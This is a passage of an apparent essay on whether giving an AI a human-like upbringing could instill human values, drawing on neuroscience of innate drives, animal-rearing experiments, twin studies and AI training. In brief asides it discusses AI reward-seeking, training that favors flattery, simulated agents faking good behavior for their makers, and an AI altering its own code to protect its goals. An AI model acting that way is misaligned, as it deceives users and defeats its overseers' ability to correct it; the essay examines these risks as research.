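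Turner's argument leaves such indirect routes open, and they could be complicated. One commenter on the essay gave the example of imprinting. A newly hatched gosling follows almost any large thing that moves nearby. Its genes don't encode what its mother looks like, but she is nearly always the large moving thing, so a crude detector is enough to attach the gosling to her while it learns her appearance. Another commenter pointed out that animals regulated hunger and sought mates long before they had a cortex. Genes could specify goals in terms of these older bodily signals, and the cortex could learn which things affect them. Turner found this plausible but didn't see how it would make love for one's family easier to explain.

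### How an innate reaction finds a learned idea

Steven Byrnes, whose work Marblestone builds on, agrees that genes cannot address learned ideas directly. His *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) divides the brain into two parts, and he starts from this division to explain how innate drives still reach those ideas.

The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of it in advance. It runs reflexes such as goosebumps and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes argues that people and squirrels have roughly similar learning subsystems, and that people learn to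 seek status while squirrels learn to bury nuts largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

The steering subsystem also has its own sensory circuits. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape may be a bird of prey. Genes can attach this response to visual circuits in the brainstem because those circuits are mostly innate. The visual cortex may not have learned to recognize the shape, and could store it in any of a great many neurons, so genes can't attach the response there. But people also have feelings about debt, popularity and soy sauce, which brainstem circuits cannot represent.

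Byrnes's solution is a large set of predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he explains them using the fear of spiders. When a spider scuttles past a child, an innate detector in her brainstem responds and her heart pounds. A predictor, probably in the striatum or amygdala, uses signals from many neurons in her cortex to forecast this reaction. Suppose the forecast was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reaction was 1. The error is 0.8, and the brain reduces it by strengthening the predictor's connections from cortical neurons that were active at the time, including some that represent spiders.

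After the child has encountered a few spiders, the predictor responds to the idea of one and can set off the reaction itself. Her heart then pounds when her brother tells her there is a spider behind her. Her genes supplied a detector, a reaction and a predictor with plenty of inputs. They did not have to specify which neurons would represent spiders, because learning connected the right ones.

If the child was daydreaming about a pop star when the spider appeared, the predictor could have learned to respond to the pop star. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing her attention onto the spider, which pushes the daydream out of her mind. Udell's version of credit assignment, in which a reward might strengthen everything active in the previous 30 seconds, has no comparable safeguard.

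Marblestone uses laughter as an example in Asterisk. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as in a play fight. Researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which fit this description. As a child comes to understand more, the predictor for laughter can respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety. As an adult, she can then laugh at a joke about her boss without her genes having to encode anything about bosses or jokes.

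If this is right, the genome can influence how people feel about ideas it could not specify. Premise 2 then depends on how many of these innate reactions there are and how complex their triggers are. Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds to thousands of predictors, each with its own signal from the steering subsystem. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and others predict particular reactions such as crying or running away.

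### Rats that had never needed salt

An experiment on rats shows that an innate drive can change the effect of something learned. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), each time a metal lever came out of the wall, a tube delivered unpleasantly salty water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

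After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the levers appeared without any salt or sugar water. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it down over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. When the salt water returned later that day, the rats mostly reacted as if they liked it. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they again became wary of the lever.

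Based on past reward and punishment alone, the rats should have avoided the lever. It had always been followed by a taste that disgusted them, and they had never tasted strong salt while craving it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain works out how much to want something at the moment the animal encounters it, by combining what it has learned with the current state of the body.

*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* describes a similar effect with places. Rats drank a salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When they could later choose freely between the compartments, with no drinks available, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters swapped which rats were deprived, the preferences also swapped.

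A Thought Assessor could explain these results if it forecast saltiness, rather than only whether something good or bad was coming. The lever would trigger a forecast of salt, and innate circuits that had detected a sodium shortage would make that forecast attractive. The details are unsettled, and Byrnes has marked his first account of the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, as out of date and full of mistakes.

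For premise 2, the result means that past rewards don't fully explain the rat's behavior. An artificial rat with the same lever training, including the same rewards and punishments, but no appetite for salt would have stayed away from the lever. Shard theorists can add such appetites to their theory, since they already accept innate circuits. But those circuits would then do more than strengthen whatever came before a reward. They would also provide responses to conditions the animal had never experienced. Salt hunger is an ancient drive with an obvious bodily trigger, so it is hard to say how many human values depend on anything similar.

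### Signs of an elaborate steering subsystem

Marblestone cites several findings that suggest the steering subsystem is intricate. One is a 2023 report by Fei Chen and colleagues that the mouse hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types. We would expect this if evolution had built a fairly uniform learning system and put most of its species-specific design into the part that steers it. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, so many of their cell types may have nothing to do with teaching the cortex.

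Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive a lonely mouse to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the region where flies learn associations, so even a fly seems to have many separate training signals.

Songbirds show how much computation can go into a reward. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or further from it, so the reward depends on a comparison inside the bird's brain. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals weaken and it performs the song as learned. An engineer could not reproduce this reward with an external sensor, as one could for sugar. Marblestone nonetheless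 describes Byrnes's theory as far from validated in its details, and none of these findings shows that people have Thought Assessors for shame or friendship.

### Rewards for sympathy and approval

The innate rewards that matter most to the argument about human values are social. Byrnes proposes that a single circuit in the steering subsystem accounts for much of our concern about how other people feel and what they think of us.

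Suppose Ana notices that her friend Zoe looks miserable. Innate detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to Zoe's face and voice and switch on a signal that Ana is thinking about another person. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws Ana's attention away from her own bodily feelings, so any feelings her cortex represents at that moment are ones she associates with Zoe. A predictor that learned to recognize displeasure from Ana's own experience now responds to Zoe's. Because the signal for another person is on at the same time, the steering subsystem can treat the displeasure as someone else's.

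What happens next depends on whether Ana regards Zoe as a friend and on how important the encounter feels. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but a simplified version fits in a formula:

r = a × f × p

Let p be how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, a is how important the encounter feels, and the reward r is the product of all three. Suppose Zoe is Ana's friend, with f at 1 and a at 0.5. If Zoe is miserable, with p at −0.8, Ana receives a reward of −0.4, which makes her want Zoe to feel better. If Zoe were an enemy, with f at −1, the same misery would give Ana a reward of 0.4. The real interaction is probably not a simple product.

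In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses "sympathy reward" to mean the pleasure people feel when their friends are happy and the displeasure they feel when their friends suffer. The same circuit produces "approval reward" when the friend is thinking about them. The circuit reacts strongly to eye contact. When Zoe looks Ana in the eye, Zoe is usually thinking about Ana, so if Zoe looks pleased, she is probably pleased with Ana. Ana therefore learns to want people to like her, in addition to wanting them to be happy. Byrnes attributes pride, status-seeking and much obedience to social norms to approval reward.

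Because predictors respond to thoughts, people can receive either reward just by imagining how somebody feels. This could help explain why the woman in the earlier example refuses to buy clothes made by child labor. She can picture the children's misery, or what someone she admires would think of her. Her refusal is harder to explain with shard theory's simpler account of reward.

Sympathy reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant, but looking away is often an easier way to end that feeling than helping. Byrnes thinks people help anyway partly because of approval reward, which makes them enjoy imagining that others admire them for it. An engineer who reproduced sympathy reward without approval reward might therefore build a learner that avoids anyone in trouble.

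Some people seem to lack part of this machinery. Byrnes mentions high-functioning sociopaths, including a couple he has known well, who had a good understanding of the world and themselves but appeared to lack some of the usual social instincts. If so, a person can have a capable learning subsystem and live among other people without coming to care about them in the ordinary way. These are personal observations, and sociopaths may differ from other people in upbringing as well as innate drives.

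Byrnes considers the social part of his theory speculative. He is confident that the brainstem detects other people and that predictors extend its reactions to learned ideas, but he calls his specific social circuits "oversimplified at best". In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), he says that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet found the neurons that are supposed to register friends and enemies. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still has the subtitle "a sketch". Researchers could test the proposal by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing which neurons receive its signals. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help.

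A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that although approval reward could lead people to punish rule-breakers once everyone saw punishment as a sign of good values, it is hard to see how the practice would start. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes life worse for them. Others learn to read anger as a sign of what a person cares about, and showing anger at a rule-breaker can then earn approval. This seems possible, but Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out how someone's frustration turns a friend into an enemy.

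The researcher Beren Millidge offers a rival explanation of empathy that would make premise 2 easier to defend. He argues that a brain which learns to predict its own rewards will respond to other people's emotions as a by-product, without a circuit that evolved for it. Seeing someone else get hurt resembles getting hurt, so the learned response carries over. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. A child might wince the first few times she sees another child fall, but her own knees don't hurt afterward, so a learner that corrects its errors should stop wincing. On Byrnes's view, empathy lasts because an innate circuit keeps rewarding it. If he is right, engineers would have to build that circuit instead of hoping, as Millidge's account would allow, to get empathy from ordinary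 learning.

### What twin studies say about values

Miller's main criticism of shard theory came from behavior genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in behavior. He described shard theory as a relatively "blank slate" view, in which everyone starts with the same few crude innate rewards and learns their values from experience. If so, he argued, genes should explain little of the variation in people's values, but a great deal of research shows otherwise.

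Much of it compares twins. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes are a likely reason. In the simplest calculation, heritability is

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. Suppose a questionnaire on political values gives correlations of 0.60 and 0.40. Heritability is then 2 × 0.20, or 0.40, which means that genetic differences account for 40 percent of the variation among the people studied. The shared home accounts for 0.60 − 0.40, or 20 percent, and the remaining 40 percent comes from experiences the twins did not share and from errors of measurement. The method assumes that parents and others treat identical twins no more alike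 than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 publications, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, in which the average heritability was 49 percent. He puts the heritability of political values and the main personality traits at about 40 percent. Researchers have also found some heritability in religious belief, moral intuitions and vegetarianism. For many such traits, growing up in the same home makes little difference.

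Studies that compare people's DNA directly also find genetic influence on behavior. They typically identify many variants, each with a tiny effect, and add up the effects to predict a trait. Their heritability estimates have usually been lower than those from twin studies, so the twin figures are best read as approximate.

Miller thought that changes in heritability with age were a further problem for shard theory. If genes set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall as people grow up. Instead, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. But intelligence is not a value, and the evidence on traits closer to values is more mixed. One study found that the heritability of helpful behavior rose between ages 2 and 7, but the heritability of personality seems to fall slightly with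 age.

Pope replied that he already expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, though he had not studied the field closely. As he and Turner see it, shard theory is about how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much, though it seems to rule out values that genes determine almost completely.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that learning by reinforcement should make personality heritable. He suggests that people inherit different reward circuits and gradually settle into the ways of living that suit them. A boy who finds defiance rewarding may behave at home because his parents insist on it. When he is older, he tries different jobs, friends and places to live, and learns which he likes. His parents' influence fades while his inherited reward circuits keep shaping his choices,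 so his personality reflects his genes more at 40 than at 4.

Parents also have difficulty competing with these rewards. Byrnes imagines a child who finds defiant thoughts pleasant thousands of times a day and hears praise for obedience only a few times. The praise may come when the child has secretly misbehaved, or the child may not enjoy it at all. This explanation would reconcile shard theory with heritable values, but Byrnes concedes that nobody yet knows what kind of circuit could make defiant thoughts rewarding.

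Miller also cited brain scans showing genetic influence on the wiring of the cortex itself, which shard theorists say starts out random at the local level. Byrnes answered that genes can set the large-scale wiring while the detailed connections still start without useful content. A convolutional network has an elaborate fixed layout before training but still has to learn to recognize a cow.

### What heritability leaves out

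Heritability measures differences between people and does not measure what they have in common. Genes build human hands with five fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because most people with fewer have lost them in accidents. If genes gave everyone an equal capacity to love their children, that capacity would have zero heritability. Twin studies therefore cannot show how much of human values comes from the genome, and they are least informative about the most widely shared values.

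High heritability doesn't show that genes specify a trait directly. A person who inherits a small, weak body has more to fear from aggressive people and may learn to be anxious. Anxiety would then be partly heritable even if no gene affected it directly. Heritability also depends on the population. If every child in a country had the same upbringing, the remaining differences would mostly be genetic, so heritability would rise without any change in genes.

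Miller's evidence refutes the version of shard theory he describes, in which everyone has the same innate rewards. It doesn't show whether the circuits that differ are simple or complicated, because a single inherited difference in how much people enjoy company could affect their friendships, politics and choice of work. But it is a reason not to expect too much from copying an upbringing, since children who grow up in the same home often end up with quite different values even though they all have human brains.

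### Whether reward circuits are architecture or training

Suppose two brothers have much the same upbringing, but one inherits a stronger sympathy reward and becomes a nurse. Someone who thinks values come from training can say the brothers' training differed because their brains rewarded different things, while someone who thinks values come from architecture can describe the same facts as a difference in their brains from birth.

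The reward circuits are anatomically part of the brain's architecture, but Marblestone classes them by their function, as a source of training signals. Byrnes, however, treats some of the steering subsystem's signals, those that determine which parts of the cortex receive the main reward, as one aspect of how the learning subsystem's architecture works.

Whether we label inherited differences in reward as training can decide the argument by itself. If all of them count as training, a large share of what genes do supports the weak version of the claim, which becomes harder to refute. It is more useful to ask what an engineer would have to build.

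Some innate rewards require very little brain-like architecture. A program that detects sugar and outputs a number could do the job of the sugar circuit without containing anything like a neuron. Sympathy reward, as Byrnes describes it, would require much more. The learner would have to represent its own feelings and be able to apply the same representations to other people. It would also need a form of attention that innate signals could redirect, and predictors that could take its thoughts as input as they formed. A network without these parts could not receive this reward, however closely its experience resembled a child's. Copying human training would then include copying some of the brain's organization, though not its cells, and the strong version of the training hypothesis would not hold for learners of every architecture.

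### How much there is to copy

Pope and Turner call the innate reward circuits "crude", and Turner's argument about learned ideas implies that they are relatively simple. Miller expects many specialized adaptations for recurring problems such as dealing with mates, relatives and rivals, some of which appear only at puberty or parenthood. Byrnes is between them and thinks people probably have dozens of innate drives. This is compatible with his proposal of hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, because most of them would forecast smaller reactions such as goosebumps.

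Byrnes has also guessed that a full description of the reward circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. These guesses show why he and the shard theorists can disagree about the word "crude" while agreeing that values are far more complicated than the rewards behind them. Engineers would have trouble reproducing the circuits because nobody knows what most of the lines for social drives should contain. The length would not stop them, since programs of several thousand lines are common.

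Premise 2 also allows engineers to replace the circuits with substitutes. That would be safe for a reward whose effects they understood, such as the taste of sugar. For sympathy or approval, they would have to know which features of human values depend on the original circuit, so that the substitute could preserve them. Pope's reason for copying the human process was that nobody can list those features.

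## What happens when an animal or a machine is raised like a human child

Giving a human upbringing to a learner with different innate circuits is one way to test how much those circuits matter. People have tried this with a chimpanzee and with wolf pups. The opposite happened in Romanian orphanages, where human children did not get an ordinary upbringing.

### A chimpanzee beside a child

In June 1931, the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella began raising Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, at home with their ten-month-old son, Donald. Kellogg had become interested in reports of children who grew up among wolves. Leaving a baby in the woods as an experiment would have been outrageous, so he put an animal in a human home instead. Benjamin and Bruce's *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin* (1982) reports that the couple worked twelve hours a day, seven days a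 week, for nine months. They tried to treat the two infants alike and tested both daily on memory, strength, obedience and other traits.

*The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) reports that Gua was better than Donald at eating with a spoon, drinking from a glass and opening doors. She was also more obedient and more inclined to kiss people for forgiveness. By the end of the experiment, she responded to phrases containing 95 different words, compared with Donald's 107. But she bit and chewed more, had a shorter attention span and was worse at imitating, and she never learned to speak.

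Gua's kisses come closest to a human value, but it is hard to know why she gave them. She may have been sorry, or she may have learned that a kiss ended a scolding. The Kelloggs were careful about inferring feelings from behavior, and usually wrote that she acted as if she was afraid, not that she was afraid.

Donald also learned from Gua. At 14 months, he began to copy her food bark. At 19 months, he was using only three words, which his parents blamed on the constant testing and the shortage of other children to play with. Benjamin and Bruce suggest that his slow speech may have been one reason the experiment stopped, along with his parents' exhaustion and Gua's growing strength. Anyone who plans to copy a human upbringing has to consider the learner's companions as well as the parents.

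A comparison of one chimpanzee and one boy can't support much of a conclusion. Chimpanzees mature faster than children, which probably accounts for some of Gua's early lead, and she had spent her first months in a different environment. If the Kelloggs had repeated the experiment, they would have started with an ape no more than a month old, placed her among older children and continued for longer. Even then, Gua would have differed from Donald in her innate rewards, mental abilities, body and cortical wiring. Her failure to speak could have come from any of these differences, so it is weak evidence about cortical architecture in particular.

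### Wolf pups and dog puppies

Wolves and dogs are a closer match because they are related and have similar bodies. In 2021, Hannah Salomons of Duke University and her colleagues compared 37 wolf pups with 44 dog puppies, aged between 5 and 18 weeks. The wolves had a more human upbringing. People fed them by hand and slept beside them from soon after birth, while the dogs lived mostly with their mothers and littermates.

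The dogs were still far more interested in people. They were 30 times as likely as the wolves to approach a stranger and five times as likely to approach someone familiar, according to Science News for Students' *Even raised by people, wolves don’t tune into you like your dog*. The researchers also hid food in one of two bowls and pointed to it. Of 31 dogs, 17 consistently chose the correct bowl, but none of 26 wolves did better than chance. The two groups performed about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so a general difference in intelligence is an unlikely explanation.

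Wolves may do badly with pointing because they are less willing to look at the person who points. In a pointing task, Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, found that hand-raised wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact and struggled more in the handler's arms, and that wolf pups bit the handler more. An animal that doesn't look at people has fewer chances to learn from them, so differences in what animals find attractive could affect what they come to know.

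Later research has mostly confirmed that dogs look at people more than wolves do, even after identical rearing. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* (2024) reviews this work and mentions a rival explanation, that a wolf may keep working on an impossible puzzle when a dog would turn to a person. But *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* (2015) argues that wolves are at least as attentive and tolerant toward one another as dogs are, and that dogs' cooperation with people grew out of these traits. If so, domestication may have redirected existing social abilities toward people more than it created new ones.

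Genetic evidence is consistent with a change in dogs' social motivation. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* (2025) describes variants linked to dogs' friendliness toward people that are also associated with unusually high sociability in humans.

These comparisons are evidence against the view that a loving home is enough. They are less of a problem for shard theorists, who can say that dogs find people more rewarding than wolves do. But thousands of years of breeding also changed dogs' fearfulness, rate of development and brains, and no one has separated these effects. The outcomes are also social behaviors rather than values in the sense most people care about. A puppy that runs up to a stranger may like people, expect food, or be unafraid.

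### Children who missed an ordinary upbringing

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project varied upbringing within a single species, humans. Its researchers recruited 136 children whose parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after, and who were living in institutions where a few staff looked after many children. They drew slips of paper from a hat to assign half the children to foster families and half to the usual care. The fostered children moved at an average age of about 22 months, and social workers encouraged their foster parents to commit themselves to the child. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are likely to be effects of the placement.

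The researchers followed the children until they were 16 to 18. On average, those assigned to foster care had higher IQs, grew better and had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. They also had fewer attachment disorders, such as not seeking comfort from anyone or going off readily with strangers. The benefits for IQ and attachment lasted, and were about a third to three-fifths of a standard deviation. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that the foster care group was also better at managing everyday life, and that the quality of caregiving helped explain the difference.

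The figures probably understate the effect of family life, because the groups became more alike over time. Romania was closing its institutions, and by age 18 all but 13 of the children assigned to usual care had moved to families. In the foster care group, 37 of 65 children had left their original foster family.

The outcome nearest to values is a set of callous-unemotional traits, which include indifference to other people's feelings and a lack of guilt. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that the trial's groups did not differ significantly in their average scores at age 12, but children in the usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high levels of these traits. The effect was stronger in boys. For them, it depended partly on how well a caregiver had responded to their distress at age three and a half, but not significantly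 on the caregiver's warmth. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* reports that children who had lived in institutions also had more of these traits than children who had never lived in one.

This is some evidence that care affects whether a child comes to care about others, but the result appears only at a cut-off and not in the averages, so it may depend on a few children. The finding about distress also suggests that particular exchanges matter, such as someone coming when the child cries, and not just general affection.

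A second group of Romanian children, adopted by British families after the communist government fell in 1989, shows how long the effects can last. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025) reports that those who had spent less than six months in institutions were largely unaffected. *Do natural experiments have an important future* (2019) describes emotional problems, inattention and overfamiliarity with strangers among those who had spent longer, which continued into adulthood despite years in good homes. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) reports that children who received therapy or special educational support tended to improve more, but this help was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the improvement.

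Severe neglect can stunt a brain's growth, so these children may have differed from others in their brains as well as their experiences. Foster care also brought several changes at once, including more conversation, more stimulation and a stable attachment. Still, the Romanian studies establish that human genes don't produce normal social development without a reasonably normal upbringing, and the wolf pups show that a human upbringing isn't enough without suitable genes.

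### The detached lever

Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) draws a lesson for AI from the second of these points. The title refers to a science-fiction plot in which a spaceship captain finds a lever that lets an enemy ship fly straight through asteroids. He pries the lever off and takes it home, and his own ship can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky argues that people who want to make an AI kind by giving it loving parents are making the captain's mistake.

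1. Kindness works on children because evolution gave them machinery that responds to it. A fish or a lizard would get nothing out of the same upbringing.
2. A response that depends on circumstances takes more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs whatever makes the fur, a way of sensing cold and a connection between them.
3. People overlook this machinery because every child they know has it, while they can see upbringings differ.
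4. An AI will not have the machinery unless its designers supply it.
5. Kind treatment alone will therefore not make an AI kind.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and says that being raised by loving parents would not change that goal. He adds that programmers who don't know how to make an AI unconditionally nice also don't know how to make one that becomes nice in response to good parenting, which is harder.

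The wolf pups and much of what Byrnes says about social rewards support step 1. Yudkowsky also points to creole languages. Children who grow up hearing an ungrammatical mixture of languages end up speaking a language with a proper grammar, so they aren't just copying what they hear. Linguists disagree about how much of that grammar is innate, but the general point doesn't depend on how much.

The argument's weak spot is step 4. Yudkowsky was thinking of programmers who would have to write each emotional response line by line. Engineers now often train networks by reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of the answers as the reward. The network's behavior comes to depend on how people treat it, although nobody has written the individual responses.

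This also weakens step 2. One reader of the essay pointed out that a general ability can be simpler than a restricted one. A program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. Similarly, a single learning rule can produce thousands of conditional responses that nobody designed. The paperclip example also assumes an AI whose goal was complete before its upbringing began, but a new network gets its goals, if it gets any, partly from its upbringing.

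But a rating affects a network differently from the way a parent's approval affects a child. Suppose a user shows the network a hopeless business plan. If raters give honest criticism 6 out of 10 and warm encouragement 8, training will favor encouragement, even if the raters are kind. A child might learn to flatter from the same reactions. But if Byrnes is right about sympathy, she would also feel bad when her friend went bankrupt, and that would discourage her from flattering. The network gets only the rating, unless someone adds another signal.

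Kindness that doesn't affect the reward would do even less. Engineers might, for example, reward a network only when its programs pass automatic tests, but begin every task with an affectionate message. The affection would be a detached lever in Yudkowsky's sense, because the reward wouldn't depend on how the network responded to it. Language models are more complicated, since they learn a great deal about kindness from human writing before anyone rates their answers.

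When a reader asked whether a grown AI would depend on the environment that raised it, Yudkowsky replied that this would depend on how programmers had designed the young AI to respond to its environment. This version of the argument applies to training an AI by rewarding behavior people approve of, as well as to hand-written code. It implies that calling such training an upbringing is no reason to expect a human-like result, but not that the training must fail.

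### Innate drives first, then a childhood

Byrnes largely agrees with Yudkowsky, but turns the objection into a plan. He sums it up in a formula that he calls somewhat oversimplified:

suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AI with prosocial goals and values

Neuroscientists would first work out how the circuits behind human social instincts operate. Engineers would then build versions of them into an AI, preferably without the desire for power or the pleasure in other people's misfortunes. Byrnes thinks compassion for friends and pleasure in an enemy's suffering come from separable circuits, so engineers might strengthen the first and remove the second. He expects side effects, however, and warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

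David Jilk and colleagues proposed something similar in 2017, in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. They would also reverse-engineer human social instincts and install them in the AI before raising it in a loving human family. Yudkowsky's argument does not apply to this proposal, because the AI would already have the instincts that such an upbringing depends on.

Byrnes suspects that raising a machine in such a family would work but doubts that it is practical. Computer chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if a machine were 10,000 times worse than a brain at doing many things at once, it could still run 1,000 times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. But people can't talk 1,000 times faster, so if the upbringing included 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversation alone would take about seven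 months. Engineers could shorten this by having copies of the AI talk to different people and then merging what the copies learned, but a rival team that skipped the conversations might still finish much sooner.

He therefore speculates that an AI might learn mostly by watching sped-up videos of people, with labels showing which characters deserve admiration. He bases this on his belief that children learn more by watching others than by interacting with them, and he cites anthropological work suggesting that adults in most cultures do little direct teaching. The Romanian children are a reason for caution, because it mattered that somebody responded to them, and a video can't respond.

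If an AI resembled people in every respect, engineers could predict its behavior from theirs. But it will lack a human body and a place in a human community, and neuroscientists are unlikely to work out every social circuit in the brain. It might also have ten times as many artificial neurons as would fit in a human brain. Byrnes concludes that engineers will need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Nobody has one, so engineers can't tell which parts of the human process are safe to leave out.

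In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), the AI researcher Jacob Cannell suggests getting that knowledge by trial and error. He proposes raising agents in simulated worlds, with designs modeled on the brain's mechanisms for empathy and love. The worlds would contain no computers and no hint that they were simulations, so the agents would have no reason to fake their behavior for their makers. Researchers would watch how the agents treated one another over whole lifetimes, keep the designs that produced altruists, and repeat the process. No human parent would be needed, so the worlds could run as fast as the hardware allowed.

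Cannell's method would let researchers raise thousands of agents while changing only the innate drives, or only the architecture, which no animal study can do. The main risk is that the agents' good behavior may not carry over from the simulation to reality. An agent that is generous in a medieval village has not yet met the people, machines and opportunities it would find outside, and its kindness might extend only to creatures like itself. The agents would also grow up mainly in one another's company, and Donald's barking suggests that a young learner copies whoever is around. Byrnes thinks tests in sealed-off environments are useful but doubts they would be enough without a theory.

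### What adult life can undo

Byrnes has a further objection to these plans, which all rely on childhood. He expects a brain-like AI to keep learning for as long as it operates. Its programmers can choose its early environment, but eventually it will act in the real world, which they do not control, and its experiences there will continue to train it. Parents are in a similar position, as with the defiant boy who behaves only while he lives at home. Byrnes's starting assumption is that, after long enough, an AI's conduct will reflect its innate drives and current surroundings, and hardly reflect its childhood.

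A simple model shows the reasoning. Let h be the strength of a habit of honesty, from 0 to 1, and let e be the strength that the present environment and the learner's own rewards will support. Each day, the habit moves a fraction k of the way toward that level:

h ← h + k(e − h)

Suppose a careful childhood leaves h at 0.9, but honesty is rewarded so little in the outside world that e is only 0.2. With k at 0.01, the habit falls to about 0.46 after 100 days and 0.22 after a year. By then, an AI whose dishonest childhood left it at 0.1 would be at almost the same level. An engineer could change e, with lasting effect, by giving the AI an innate drive that made honesty rewarding in itself.

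Byrnes calls this picture oversimplified and gives several reasons why childhood still matters. People from very different cultures and religions continue to disagree about what makes a good life, so a human lifetime is evidently too short to erase the effects of their upbringing. A capable AI might do something irreversible in its first week, while h was still close to the value its childhood gave it. It might also alter its own code to protect its current goals, which in the model means setting k to zero. Finally, an AI's childhood could be far stranger than any human's, with stranger effects.

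The model also leaves out the learner's choice of environment. Udell's student was choosing what would train her next when she turned down a law school that she thought would feed her egotism. An honest person can look for honest friends and avoid jobs that require lying, which keeps e high. If an AI's early values guide its choices in this way, a designed childhood could have effects long after it ended. But this works only if the AI foresees how an experience will change it and has some say over which experiences it gets.

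The British adoptees are the best human evidence on how long early experience can matter, since more than six months of severe deprivation had effects that remained after two decades of family life. But their difficulties may come more from damage to the developing brain than from what they learned. The effects of a good childhood might not last in the same way, and the twin studies suggest that those of an ordinary upbringing often don't. Extreme childhoods seem to have lasting effects more reliably than well-planned ones, which is discouraging for engineers who hope to do most of their work early.

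## Whether reinforced networks form context-bound values or seek reward

Every plan for raising a machine like a child assumes that rewards will affect a network roughly as they affect a child. Researchers can test this assumption (premise 3) far more directly than they can test claims about children, because they can log every reward a network receives, save copies of it at different stages of training, and alter its internal activity to see what changes.

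Shard theory predicts that reinforcement will give a network several goals rather than a general pursuit of reward. Each goal should be strongest in situations like those where it earned rewards, and when a situation triggers two of them, they should compete. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner imagined an AI that learns to pick up trash. The rewards strengthen a rule like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it", which can operate without any representation of reward.

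The rival prediction is that a sufficiently capable network will learn that it is being scored and will seek a high score whatever the task. In ordinary training, the two kinds of network behave alike because picking up trash earns the score. They behave differently only when doing the task is no longer the way to get a high score.

### The maze-solving network

Shard theorists first thought they could see shards in a network that moved a cartoon mouse through mazes. Turner and colleagues described it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It was a convolutional network with a few million connections, which another team had trained by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze, so going to the top right corner earned almost the same rewards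 as going to the cheese.

When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner instead. It was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to the junction where the two routes split.

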